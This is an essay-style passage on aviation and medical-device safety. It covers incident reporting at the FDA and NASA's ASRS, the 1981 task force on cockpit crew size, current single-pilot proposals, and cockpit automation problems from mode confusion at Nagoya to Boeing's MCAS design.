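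GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers filed about 282,700 reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994, nearly four times as many as in the previous four years. Silicone breast implants accounted for almost a third of manufacturers' reports from 1992 to 1994, and GAO could not tell how much of the growth had started with hospitals. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year from hospitals and other facilities, but they sent about 3,200. Over four years, these facilities reported 978 deaths to the FDA, while manufacturers reported 5,976. Different reporting criteria may explain part of that difference, but the FDA had concluded from its 1993 figures that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding".

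Fifteen health professionals at the FDA, fourteen of them nurses, evaluated around 100,000 reports a year. The agency gave priority to deaths and serious injuries, and almost 50,000 malfunction reports sat in a backlog, some of them for nearly two years. The FDA said it had screened these for immediate hazards. Its choice is understandable, but it delays early warnings, because those depend on catching malfunctions before they hurt anyone. A report of the blown fuses that led Frank Borger to the Therac-20's software bug would have had low priority under this policy.

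GAO also reviewed 30 reports that had originated at hospitals or similar facilities. In 29 of them, it found neither a final cause nor a description of any corrective action. People who reported problems seldom learned what the FDA had done, and an official told GAO that replying to each of them would take too many staff.

The system did sometimes work. A dialysis nurse reported that eight patients, three of whom died, had fallen ill during treatment. Investigators found that aluminium from a pump had leached into the dialysis solution, and the FDA issued a safety alert in May 1992. The agency also linked a quarter of its recalls between 1985 and 1995 to event reports, although that figure does not separate reports of near misses from reports of deaths.

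The FDA later had more success with a smaller group of hospitals, an approach GAO had recommended in 1986. Its MedSun network has included more than 350 facilities, and the agency sends participants information about the problems they report. According to GAO, they have sent an average of about 7.5 reports per hospital a year, compared with 0.045 before. Some of that increase may reflect which hospitals joined. But MedSun has often given the FDA its first sign of a problem, which the agency had struggled to get from the much larger national system. The FDA declined to send trend analyses to everyone else, citing a lack of staff.

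### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

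The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025). For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has little reason to report it to the agency that can suspend her licence.

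NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who file reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The form still carries the sender's name at this stage so that an analyst can telephone with questions, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. NASA then removes the strip that identifies the sender, returns it as proof that they reported, and destroys the original form.

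She may need that proof to claim the limited immunity the FAA offers. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if the violation was inadvertent and she reported it within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or lack of competence, and it does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. In 2025 it received an average of 11,000 a month, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to someone with the authority to fix it. In 2023 it passed on a report about the holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, and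 said it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. A pilot could have turned the opposite way from what a controller expected.

NASA also says that ASRS contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, a binding FAA rule that forbids crews from doing non-essential tasks during critical phases of flight. This is NASA's assessment of its own programme, and it doesn't establish whether the FAA would have made the rule anyway.

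### Protection and power

| | Device reporting after 1990 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and health facilities, by law; individuals voluntarily | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily |
| Who receives the report | The manufacturer, the FDA or both | NASA |
| Protection | Limits on naming the facility and on using reports in lawsuits | Removal of identities; limited immunity from FAA penalties |
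| Who analyses it | Mostly nurses, in the mid-1990s | Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics |
| Feedback | Occasional alerts; little on individual cases | Proof of receipt, a monthly newsletter and a public database |
| Power to act | The FDA can order some corrections | None; NASA relies on others |

ASRS is voluntary, yet it attracts many more reports from the frontline than the compulsory system did. Protection from blame probably explains much of the difference. FDA officials and medical representatives told GAO that fear of liability discouraged reporting, particularly when a user's mistake was involved. The Act kept the report itself out of civil cases, but a hospital could still fear a lawsuit over the injury. ASRS offers more immediate protection to the person who made the mistake.

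Aviation and health care also differ in ways that copying NASA's reporting form would not change. Pilots can die from the hazards they report, while nurses usually report hazards that threaten someone else. GAO counted more than 100,000 device products in use in the United States, so two hospitals with similar problems may not own the same machine.

NASA's independence makes it easier to trust but also means it cannot order repairs. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, and an airport, an airline or the FAA still had to act on each alert.

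### What a count of reports can't show

Neither system can measure how dangerous a machine is, because nobody knows what share of problems people report. Reports could fall because equipment is safer, because people use it less or because they keep more problems to themselves. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. When reports of rule violations fell in a separate programme run by a charter aviation safety foundation, the foundation cautioned that employees might just be taking part less, according to AIN. NASA called a surge in ASRS reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

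Immunity also affects which problems people report. It gives pilots a personal reason to file when they may have broken a rule, but not when they notice an odd but harmless response from the autopilot. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) warned that if surveillance is weak, a lack of reported injuries gives little confidence that the regulator's reviews of devices are working.

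Malfunctions are particularly hard to recognize in medical AI. In 1997, GAO defined a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that a program for reading scans will find nine in ten cancers. The program will miss one in ten even when it works as specified, so a radiologist who catches a single miss can't tell whether the program is faulty. She would need results from many patients, which a form about one incident doesn't provide. If nobody else reads the scan, there may be no report until the patient becomes ill.

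## Were pilots right that automation could not replace a crew member?

Airline pilots' warnings about automation should be easier to check than the physicists' warnings about the Therac-25, because the airline industry counts its flights and investigates its accidents. The physicists had a few injuries to study and no count of the treatments that had gone well. Around 1980 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US union, argued that new jets needed three people in the cockpit. A presidential task force compared the records of jets flown by two and by three, and decided against the union. Pilots now oppose plans to have one person fly alone, and this time the regulator's own researchers have given them support.

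### The third seat

The third seat belonged to the flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems, usually from a side-facing panel. After the Second World War, pilots began asking for engineers on all four-engine airliners. They had counted the dials, switches and levers that needed their attention: 188 in the pre-war DC-3 and 445 in the new DC-6. In 1948, after a run of fatal crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board required an engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, called the rule odd in the staff magazine, FAA's *World* (1981). Weight had nothing to do with workload, the lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and the rule did not cover the lighter DC-4, the type involved in most of the crashes.

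When jets arrived, the argument also became about jobs. By Komons's account, one Boeing 707 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots than one of those planes. In 1956 ALPA demanded that a qualified pilot fill every crew position on a jet, including seats held by members of a rival engineers' union. American Airlines kept its engineers but feared a pilots' strike, so it also paid for a fourth person, nicknamed the "featherbird", who sat in the observer's seat with no meaningful duties. Komons was writing for a regulator that had just been on the other side of the crew dispute, but the episode still helps explain why airlines later heard the union's safety arguments as demands for work.

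In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began to judge each design by its crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Some airlines still flew the 737 with three for years because of union contracts or arbitrators' rulings. When the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a more automated version of the DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980, ALPA objected strongly.

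The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to the task force. President Reagan appointed it three days later. His memorandum explains that the FAA had no Administrator or Deputy Administrator to review the decision, and doesn't mention a strike.

### What the union argued

ALPA and the Flight Engineers' International Association argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety, according to McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. They did not generally claim that two-pilot jets were unsafe. Two pilots could manage a routine flight, but simultaneous traffic, radio calls and equipment faults could overwhelm them. The unions considered automation less reliable than manufacturers claimed and said that it often added work.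 Airlines could also legally dispatch an aircraft with some automated equipment out of order, so the devices that had justified removing the engineer might not be working.

Pilots also wanted a third crew member to look for other aircraft, restrain a pilot who collapsed, and help the other one land. Manufacturers replied that a flight engineer's collapse could be worse than a pilot's, because one of the pilots would have to leave his seat to work the engineer's panel. ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary if conditions improved.

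Its criticisms of the certification were more specific. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, had compared workload on the DC-9-80 with workload on an older DC-9 by laying out the crew's observable tasks along a timeline. This method records a pilot moving a switch, but not a pilot sitting still while working out what the autopilot will do next. The company admitted that the method missed mental workload. ALPA added that averaging the results hid the short peaks in workload that worried pilots most.

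The FAA and the manufacturer had also run a "mini-airline", in which their pilots flew realistic schedules for three days at a time, with simulated failures and incapacitations. ALPA wanted tests with ordinary airline pilots and worst-case scenarios, and a full simulator comparison of two- and three-person crews. It pointed out that the test pilots had made many errors on flights with low workload, and asked how many they would make when they were busy.

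### What the Task Force found

The members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They had 120 days. They borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and rode in cockpits on dozens of flights. They also reworked the accident statistics, because every party had produced figures that supported its own position.

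An FAA study found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents that the crew could not have influenced. The Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria more consistently, removed another 50 accidents, and found that the two-person rate was slightly higher, though not significantly. Neither Boeing nor ALPA convinced the Task Force. Boeing claimed that two-person crews were safer, while ALPA had included propeller aircraft with worse records in the two-person group.

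The Task Force then did its own study of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
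| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The last row favours the union, but the figures imply that flights with three-person crews lasted about twice as long on average, and longer cruising lowers an hourly rate. The Task Force preferred to count by departures because most accidents happen near airports.

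In 1980, two-person crews already flew about 24% of the scheduled fleet and 42% of passenger departures, and they had made over 19 million departures in more than 14 years. The Task Force found their safety record statistically indistinguishable from that of three-person crews. It concluded unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided that they passed certification. According to Komons, ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by its conclusion.

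Some evidence did support the union. In reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third member spotted the other aircraft first. The Task Force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified, and analysts often had to infer the size of the crew. The 37% is also close to the one-third expected if all three members were equally watchful, and it doesn't show that the other two would have missed the aircraft.

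But the Task Force went too far when it concluded from "indistinguishable" records that two-person crews were "at least as safe". With 74 crew-related accidents spread over ten aircraft types, a modest benefit from a third person could easily have gone unnoticed. The Task Force rejected ALPA's proposal to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes because so many other things affect performance that no practical experiment could reliably isolate the effect of crew size. That objection is fair, but it also means nobody had a good way to test the union's claim.

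### What pilots got instead

ALPA lost its case for a third crew member, but the Task Force accepted many of its other complaints. It advised the FAA to put airline pilots on certification teams, improve the way pilots rated workload, test combinations of broken equipment when deciding crew size, and hire people who understood software. It urged manufacturers to use more simulation. It also recommended better collision avoidance, fewer distractions in the cockpit, training to recognise an incapacitated colleague, and stronger immunity for people who report to NASA.

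None of this advice was binding, and the FAA was already acting on some of it. The agency had chosen its main collision-avoidance system nine days before the report came out, and had proposed the Sterile Cockpit Rule to limit distractions. The advice on certification seems more like the pilots' achievement, since it addresses criticisms they had made of the DC-9-80.

### Safety or job protection?

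The Task Force refused to treat either side as purely self-interested. It argued that pilots gain nothing by imposing costs that could ruin airlines, and that airlines gain nothing by causing crashes. This is only half convincing, because one extra salary per flight could matter enormously to a flight engineer without bankrupting the airline.

The unions' demand for a three-person crew also did not seem to follow entirely from their safety argument. They called the air traffic environment "hostile" but had not objected to smaller new airliners that would fly in it. They wanted the third crew member as a lookout, yet supported a side-facing engineer's panel, which made it harder to watch for traffic.

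These points concern the union's reasoning, not its motives. The Task Force considered motives where they could have distorted a result. In a 1969 study by United Airlines and ALPA, the third crew member on the 737 spotted more traffic than either pilot, but the Task Force discounted this finding because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the outcome. It checked the union's other claims against the records, however, and found some of the criticisms of the workload tests valid.

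Pilots also disagreed among themselves. Some pilots' associations supported two-person crews, and the union at American Airlines took a position in between. The Task Force talked to individual pilots and found that those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to think they were. This makes expert testimony hard to weigh, because pilots can be sincere and still know only one of the arrangements they are comparing. A captain who has watched engineers catch mistakes for twenty years knows that they catch them, but may never have seen how a crew of two divides the work.

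### What the later record shows

Two pilots became the normal crew, and ALPA now defends that number. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in the union's magazine, Freeze writes that ALPA accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. He calls the present the safest period in commercial passenger aviation. He also says that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, although the Task Force's chronology lists the aircraft as certified for two in 1967.

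The good safety record of two-person crews makes it very hard to argue that two people cannot safely fly a large jet. It is much weaker evidence against the union's actual claim, which was that three would be safer still. Training, collision warnings and the aircraft themselves changed over the same decades, and once airlines stopped flying with engineers, there were no three-person crews left for comparison. A third person might have prevented some accidents, even though the overall record is excellent. Pilots also complained about losing track of what the automation was doing, but this had more to do with how the cockpit worked than with crew size.

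The evidence on incapacitation is more direct. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. In on-demand flying, such as charters, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. The comparison is imperfect because charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways, but it suggests that a second healthy pilot can usually prevent an incapacitation from becoming a fatal accident.

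### From two pilots to one

On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that a long flight would need fewer pilots. A more distant proposal, *single-pilot operations*, would put one pilot on board for the whole flight, with help from automation or someone on the ground. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), EU rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

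Pilots' organisations are campaigning against both ideas under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined them, bringing in cabin crew, controllers, engineers and ground staff. On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight and calls smaller crews "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". The unions are warning about both safety and jobs, which invites the old objection that they are protecting their members' jobs.

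In 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) made a fuller safety argument in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper they submitted to the UN's aviation agency. They warned of fatigue, sudden illness and the loss of a colleague who checks every decision. They also argued that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, and that the real purpose of reducing crews is to cut labour costs.

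### The study for EASA

EASA commissioned research to find out whether a lone pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. The researchers first set out how two pilots handle each kind of event in flight, then asked what would change if one were asleep (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They went through 25 situations, from a routine handover to fire, a fuel leak and a hijacking. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and emergencies.

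If the pilot at the controls fell ill, a machine would have to detect it. An older simulation study found that a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation. The team found no device that detected the full range of problems as reliably as a person. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

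Staying awake was also a problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot would not be much help immediately after waking, since grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet while that pilot was asleep, they might have 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

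In the A350 experiment, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport for the diversion. The mistake stood until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. The researchers had no technical or procedural substitute for this cross-check. Toilet breaks were also a serious obstacle. In the experiments, the solo pilot had to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

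Some results favored the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted solo period, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots rated their workload in routine solo cruise as comfortable. The experiment on fatigue and waking had few participants, so its results are weak evidence either way.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that accidents would increase, or estimate by how much. They could not demonstrate equivalent safety partly because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to detect illness, support handovers and reduce workload, so they could not credit those systems with improving safety. The unions' paper quotes the conclusion accurately, but then says that IFALPA "concurs" that the risks are beyond tolerable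 levels, which the study does not claim.

The study also found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and concluded that savings were unlikely without such a change.

### Where the proposals stand

EASA has postponed the idea of smaller crews without ruling it out. It now wants to develop a "Smart Cockpit" for two-pilot crews, which would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. It will consider smaller crews only if experience in two-pilot flying proves that the technology makes flying safer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

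Manufacturers' public plans predate EASA's decision. Freeze reports that in 2021 the chief executive of Airbus called the planned A350 freighter a possible "candidate" for single-pilot flying. In 2022 Airbus presented operating with one pilot during cruise as an ambition for long-haul flights. EASA says the industry is still developing the technology, but two pilots remain the rule.

The FAA has recently become stricter about smaller aircraft. On 29 September 2026, it ended a roughly 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. Comoglio (2026) puts the number affected at roughly 1,250 in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

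### Who had to prove what

In both disputes, pilots warned about effects that nobody could measure well, such as mental overload and the value of another person's attention. In 1981 this uncertainty helped the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The company formally had to show that two pilots were enough, but the Task Force accepted the best tests then available, despite their known gaps, and millions of two-person flights supported the company's case. US law required the FAA to certify any design that met its minimum standards. To win, ALPA would in practice have had to prove that a third person made flying safer.

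In 2025 the manufacturers had to show that one pilot would be as safe as two, so each unanswered question counted against them. If EASA had instead required proof that a lone pilot was dangerous, the same simulator results might not have stopped the proposal.

The two proposals also differ in how much backup a pilot has. When the flight engineer left, each pilot still had a colleague who could notice a mistake or take over. A pilot flying while the other sleeps has nobody until that colleague wakes up, and the incapacitation figures suggest how much that matters. The pilots' case is stronger now than it was in 1981, even though they may be just as biased towards the crew size they know.

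The pilots probably secured the 1981 inquiry by threatening to strike, but it ruled against them. Their clearest recent success came in 2018, when Congress dropped a provision to fund research into single-pilot cargo flights. The US House of Representatives had passed the provision, but the final law left it out after ALPA's supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours. This account comes from Freeze, who is writing about his own union, but the timing is consistent with the campaign having had an effect.

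The campaign's effect on EASA is harder to see. Pilots supplied much of the study's evidence by answering the survey and flying the simulators, but that is different from union pressure. EASA said it had expected the result, because it had already made clear that cockpits would have to change first. It would probably have reached the same decision without the slogan. If the new cockpit aids perform well for several years with two pilots on board, manufacturers will have the kind of record that led to ALPA's defeat in 1981, and the unions will need to present better evidence of their own instead of pointing out gaps in other people's.

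## Why did warnings about cockpit automation wait for crashes?

The dispute over the flight engineer's seat ended in 1981 with two pilots in the cockpit and more automation to come. Pilots and researchers were already warning that crews misread what the automation was doing, lost practice at flying by hand, and were sometimes caught by surprise. Regulators studied these complaints for decades, but their most important interventions followed crashes.

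The least obvious of these problems is mode confusion. An autopilot has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling the aircraft. It might hold an altitude in one mode and climb at a chosen speed in another. Mode confusion happens when a pilot thinks the automation is in one mode but it is in another, so an ordinary action has an unexpected result.

### What pilots reported in the 1980s

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, drew on accident reports, pilots' reports to NASA, and interviews with crews and airline managers. They wrote that engineers could now automate many more cockpit tasks, so the question was whether to do so. They suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best for safety.

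One of their examples was a Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller airliner that had just taken off from Los Angeles. It carried a device that sensed when an engine lost power and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device was meant to stop pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. A broken hydraulic hose set it off on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

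Airline instructors had also noticed that pilots who relied heavily on automation lost some of their manual skill. One training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the Lockheed L-1011, a highly automated jet. The airline had doubled part of these officers' training for command of the older Boeing 707. Many pilots had begun switching off the autopilot to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost skill, so this was an advance warning. But faulty or misunderstood equipment had already contributed to fatal crashes when they warned about it.

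Wiener later surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, one of the new two-pilot jets, and published the results in 1989. About 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% said they did not understand some modes or features of the flight management computer. The survey showed that confusion was common among trained crews, but not that it was dangerous, because a surprised pilot usually works out what has happened and carries on.

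Airlines also had strong reasons to keep automating. Wiener and Curry attributed a dramatic fall in the number of planes flown into the ground to a device that warns crews of the danger, even though pilots hated its false alarms. They also cited an analysis of one large US airline, which found that a 3% fuel saving could raise its profits by 23%. To make a case for holding back, critics needed stronger evidence than complaints from pilots who had landed safely.

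### The crew and the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. Japanese investigators later worked out how a single slip turned into a crash:

1. The first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path.
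2. The captain noticed the mode and told him to disengage it, but he did not succeed.
3. The crew switched on the autopilot. Because the automation was still in go-around mode, the autopilot began to raise the nose.
4. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down towards the runway. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser, which carries the elevators, in the opposite direction.
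5. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed close to its full nose-up position. A system that guards against stalling then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and hit the ground.

The crash killed 264 people. On many aircraft, pushing hard on the control column would have disconnected the autopilot, but on this one it did not in go-around mode. After earlier incidents in which crews had struggled against the autopilot, Airbus had offered airlines a modification in 1993 that let pilots override it by force. Airbus only recommended the modification, and China Airlines had put it off until its flight computers next needed repair. The French authorities made it compulsory only after the crash.

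### What the FAA's team found in 1996

The Nagoya crash and other recent accidents led the FAA to set up a Human Factors Team, with members from the FAA, NASA and the European authorities and advisers from three universities. The team met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations and read pilots' confidential reports. The FAA published the team's findings in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

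Pilots often told the team that the automation had surprised them, asking questions such as "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The team studied aircraft from four manufacturers and heard concerns about keeping track of modes on every type. Such a widespread problem was more serious but also harder to regulate. Authorities can order a manufacturer to change a lever, but no single order could fix a weakness that ran through modern cockpit design, pilot training and airline procedures.

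The team also found that the certification rules assessed human performance mainly by workload, the issue that had dominated the argument over the third crew member. A design could pass a workload test and still lead pilots to make mistakes, so the team asked the FAA to require an evaluation of the errors each new cockpit might cause. It also wanted the FAA to review every airliner's autopilot for dangerous behaviour, and to use near misses as a measure of safety instead of waiting for accidents.

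These were only recommendations. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, researchers and the pilots' union ALPA, checked what had become of them. Some had led to binding rules, though the process was slow:

| What the 1996 team recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Better equipment to warn crews about terrain | The FAA required it in 2000 |
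| New standards for autopilots | The FAA revised its rule, 25.1329, in 2006 |
| New standards for cockpit warnings | The FAA revised its rule, 25.1322, in 2010 |
| Evaluation of errors that a design might cause | Europe adopted rule 25.1302 in 2007 and the FAA in 2013 |
| Standard layouts and names for autopilot controls | Industry groups were still discussing them, with little progress on airliners |
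| Incentives for safer design and training | Limited action |

Rule 25.1302 came closest to what pilots had been asking for. It requires equipment to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew and, as far as practicable, to let the crew manage the kinds of mistakes that manufacturers can reasonably expect in service. The FAA did not adopt it until 17 years after its own team's recommendation.

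### A safer fleet and a weaker case for rules

The best reply to the pilots' complaints is that automation helped make flying much safer. The FAA team accepted in 1996 that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. By 2013 the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, which the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credited partly to automated systems and partly to better training, procedures and safety data.

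This is a good reason not to remove automation, but it doesn't answer the complaints. The working group found that mode confusion still occurred, that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to step in, and that they had weaknesses in manual flying, including stall recovery. Wiener and Curry would have recognized all three problems 33 years earlier.

However, the low accident rate made new rules harder to justify. The working group expected it to make cost-benefit comparisons for further safety changes "very challenging". When crashes are rare, regulators can expect a new requirement to prevent only a few of them, while manufacturers can calculate its cost precisely.

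Accident rates also leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. According to the working group, pilots frequently deal with risks that arise in flight, and the aviation system depends on this, but very few data sources record their successes. A manufacturer can easily conclude from this that pilots will cope with one more fault.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing drew that conclusion about the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The aircraft was the latest version of a design from the 1960s, and its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled when close to a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest public account of how Boeing developed it is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),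 which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted:

1. A sensor near the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to 10 seconds at a time.
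3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again.
4. If the sensor was broken and kept giving a high reading, the cycle continued until the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

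Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation as a "runaway stabiliser", a familiar fault with a standard procedure, and respond within four seconds. This followed FAA guidance, but an international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies supporting it. The House committee also cited a 2016 dissertation which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

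The assumption was especially doubtful for MCAS. A false sensor reading that activated MCAS also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so a crew would have to sort out several apparent problems at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to that combination.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

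### Where the engineers' questions stopped

People at Boeing had noticed the main weaknesses years before the crashes. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot, with a colleague's help, dealt with an unwanted activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA normally uses for multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

A Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about these results, asking whether trained pilots would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and design for a catastrophic failure. Boeing chose the lower rating of "hazardous", reasoning that pilots would be trained to recognise the fault and would work as a team. Between 2015 and 2018, the finding about the slow reaction appeared in six versions of an internal document. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives,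 employees to whom the FAA delegates some of its approval work, knew of it. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share the result.

The lower rating depended on training, but Boeing was trying to minimise training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. In 2013, employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, and an authorised representative agreed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and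 investigators could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The issue came up again in June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly countered a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. When asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing later delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor.

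Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that a false reading did not require a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to cope using well-known techniques. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign that March, told investigators that he had not known at the time about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second reaction.

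These exchanges should be read with caution because the committee's staff selected them from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, after two crashes had shown which questions mattered. Engineers routinely ask what happens when a part fails, and most of these messages read more like queries than warnings. Even so, the engineers identified the single sensor and the repeated commands, which were central to both accidents. Colleagues answered with opinions about what pilots would do, which could have been tested in a simulator with ordinary airline crews and realistic alarms.

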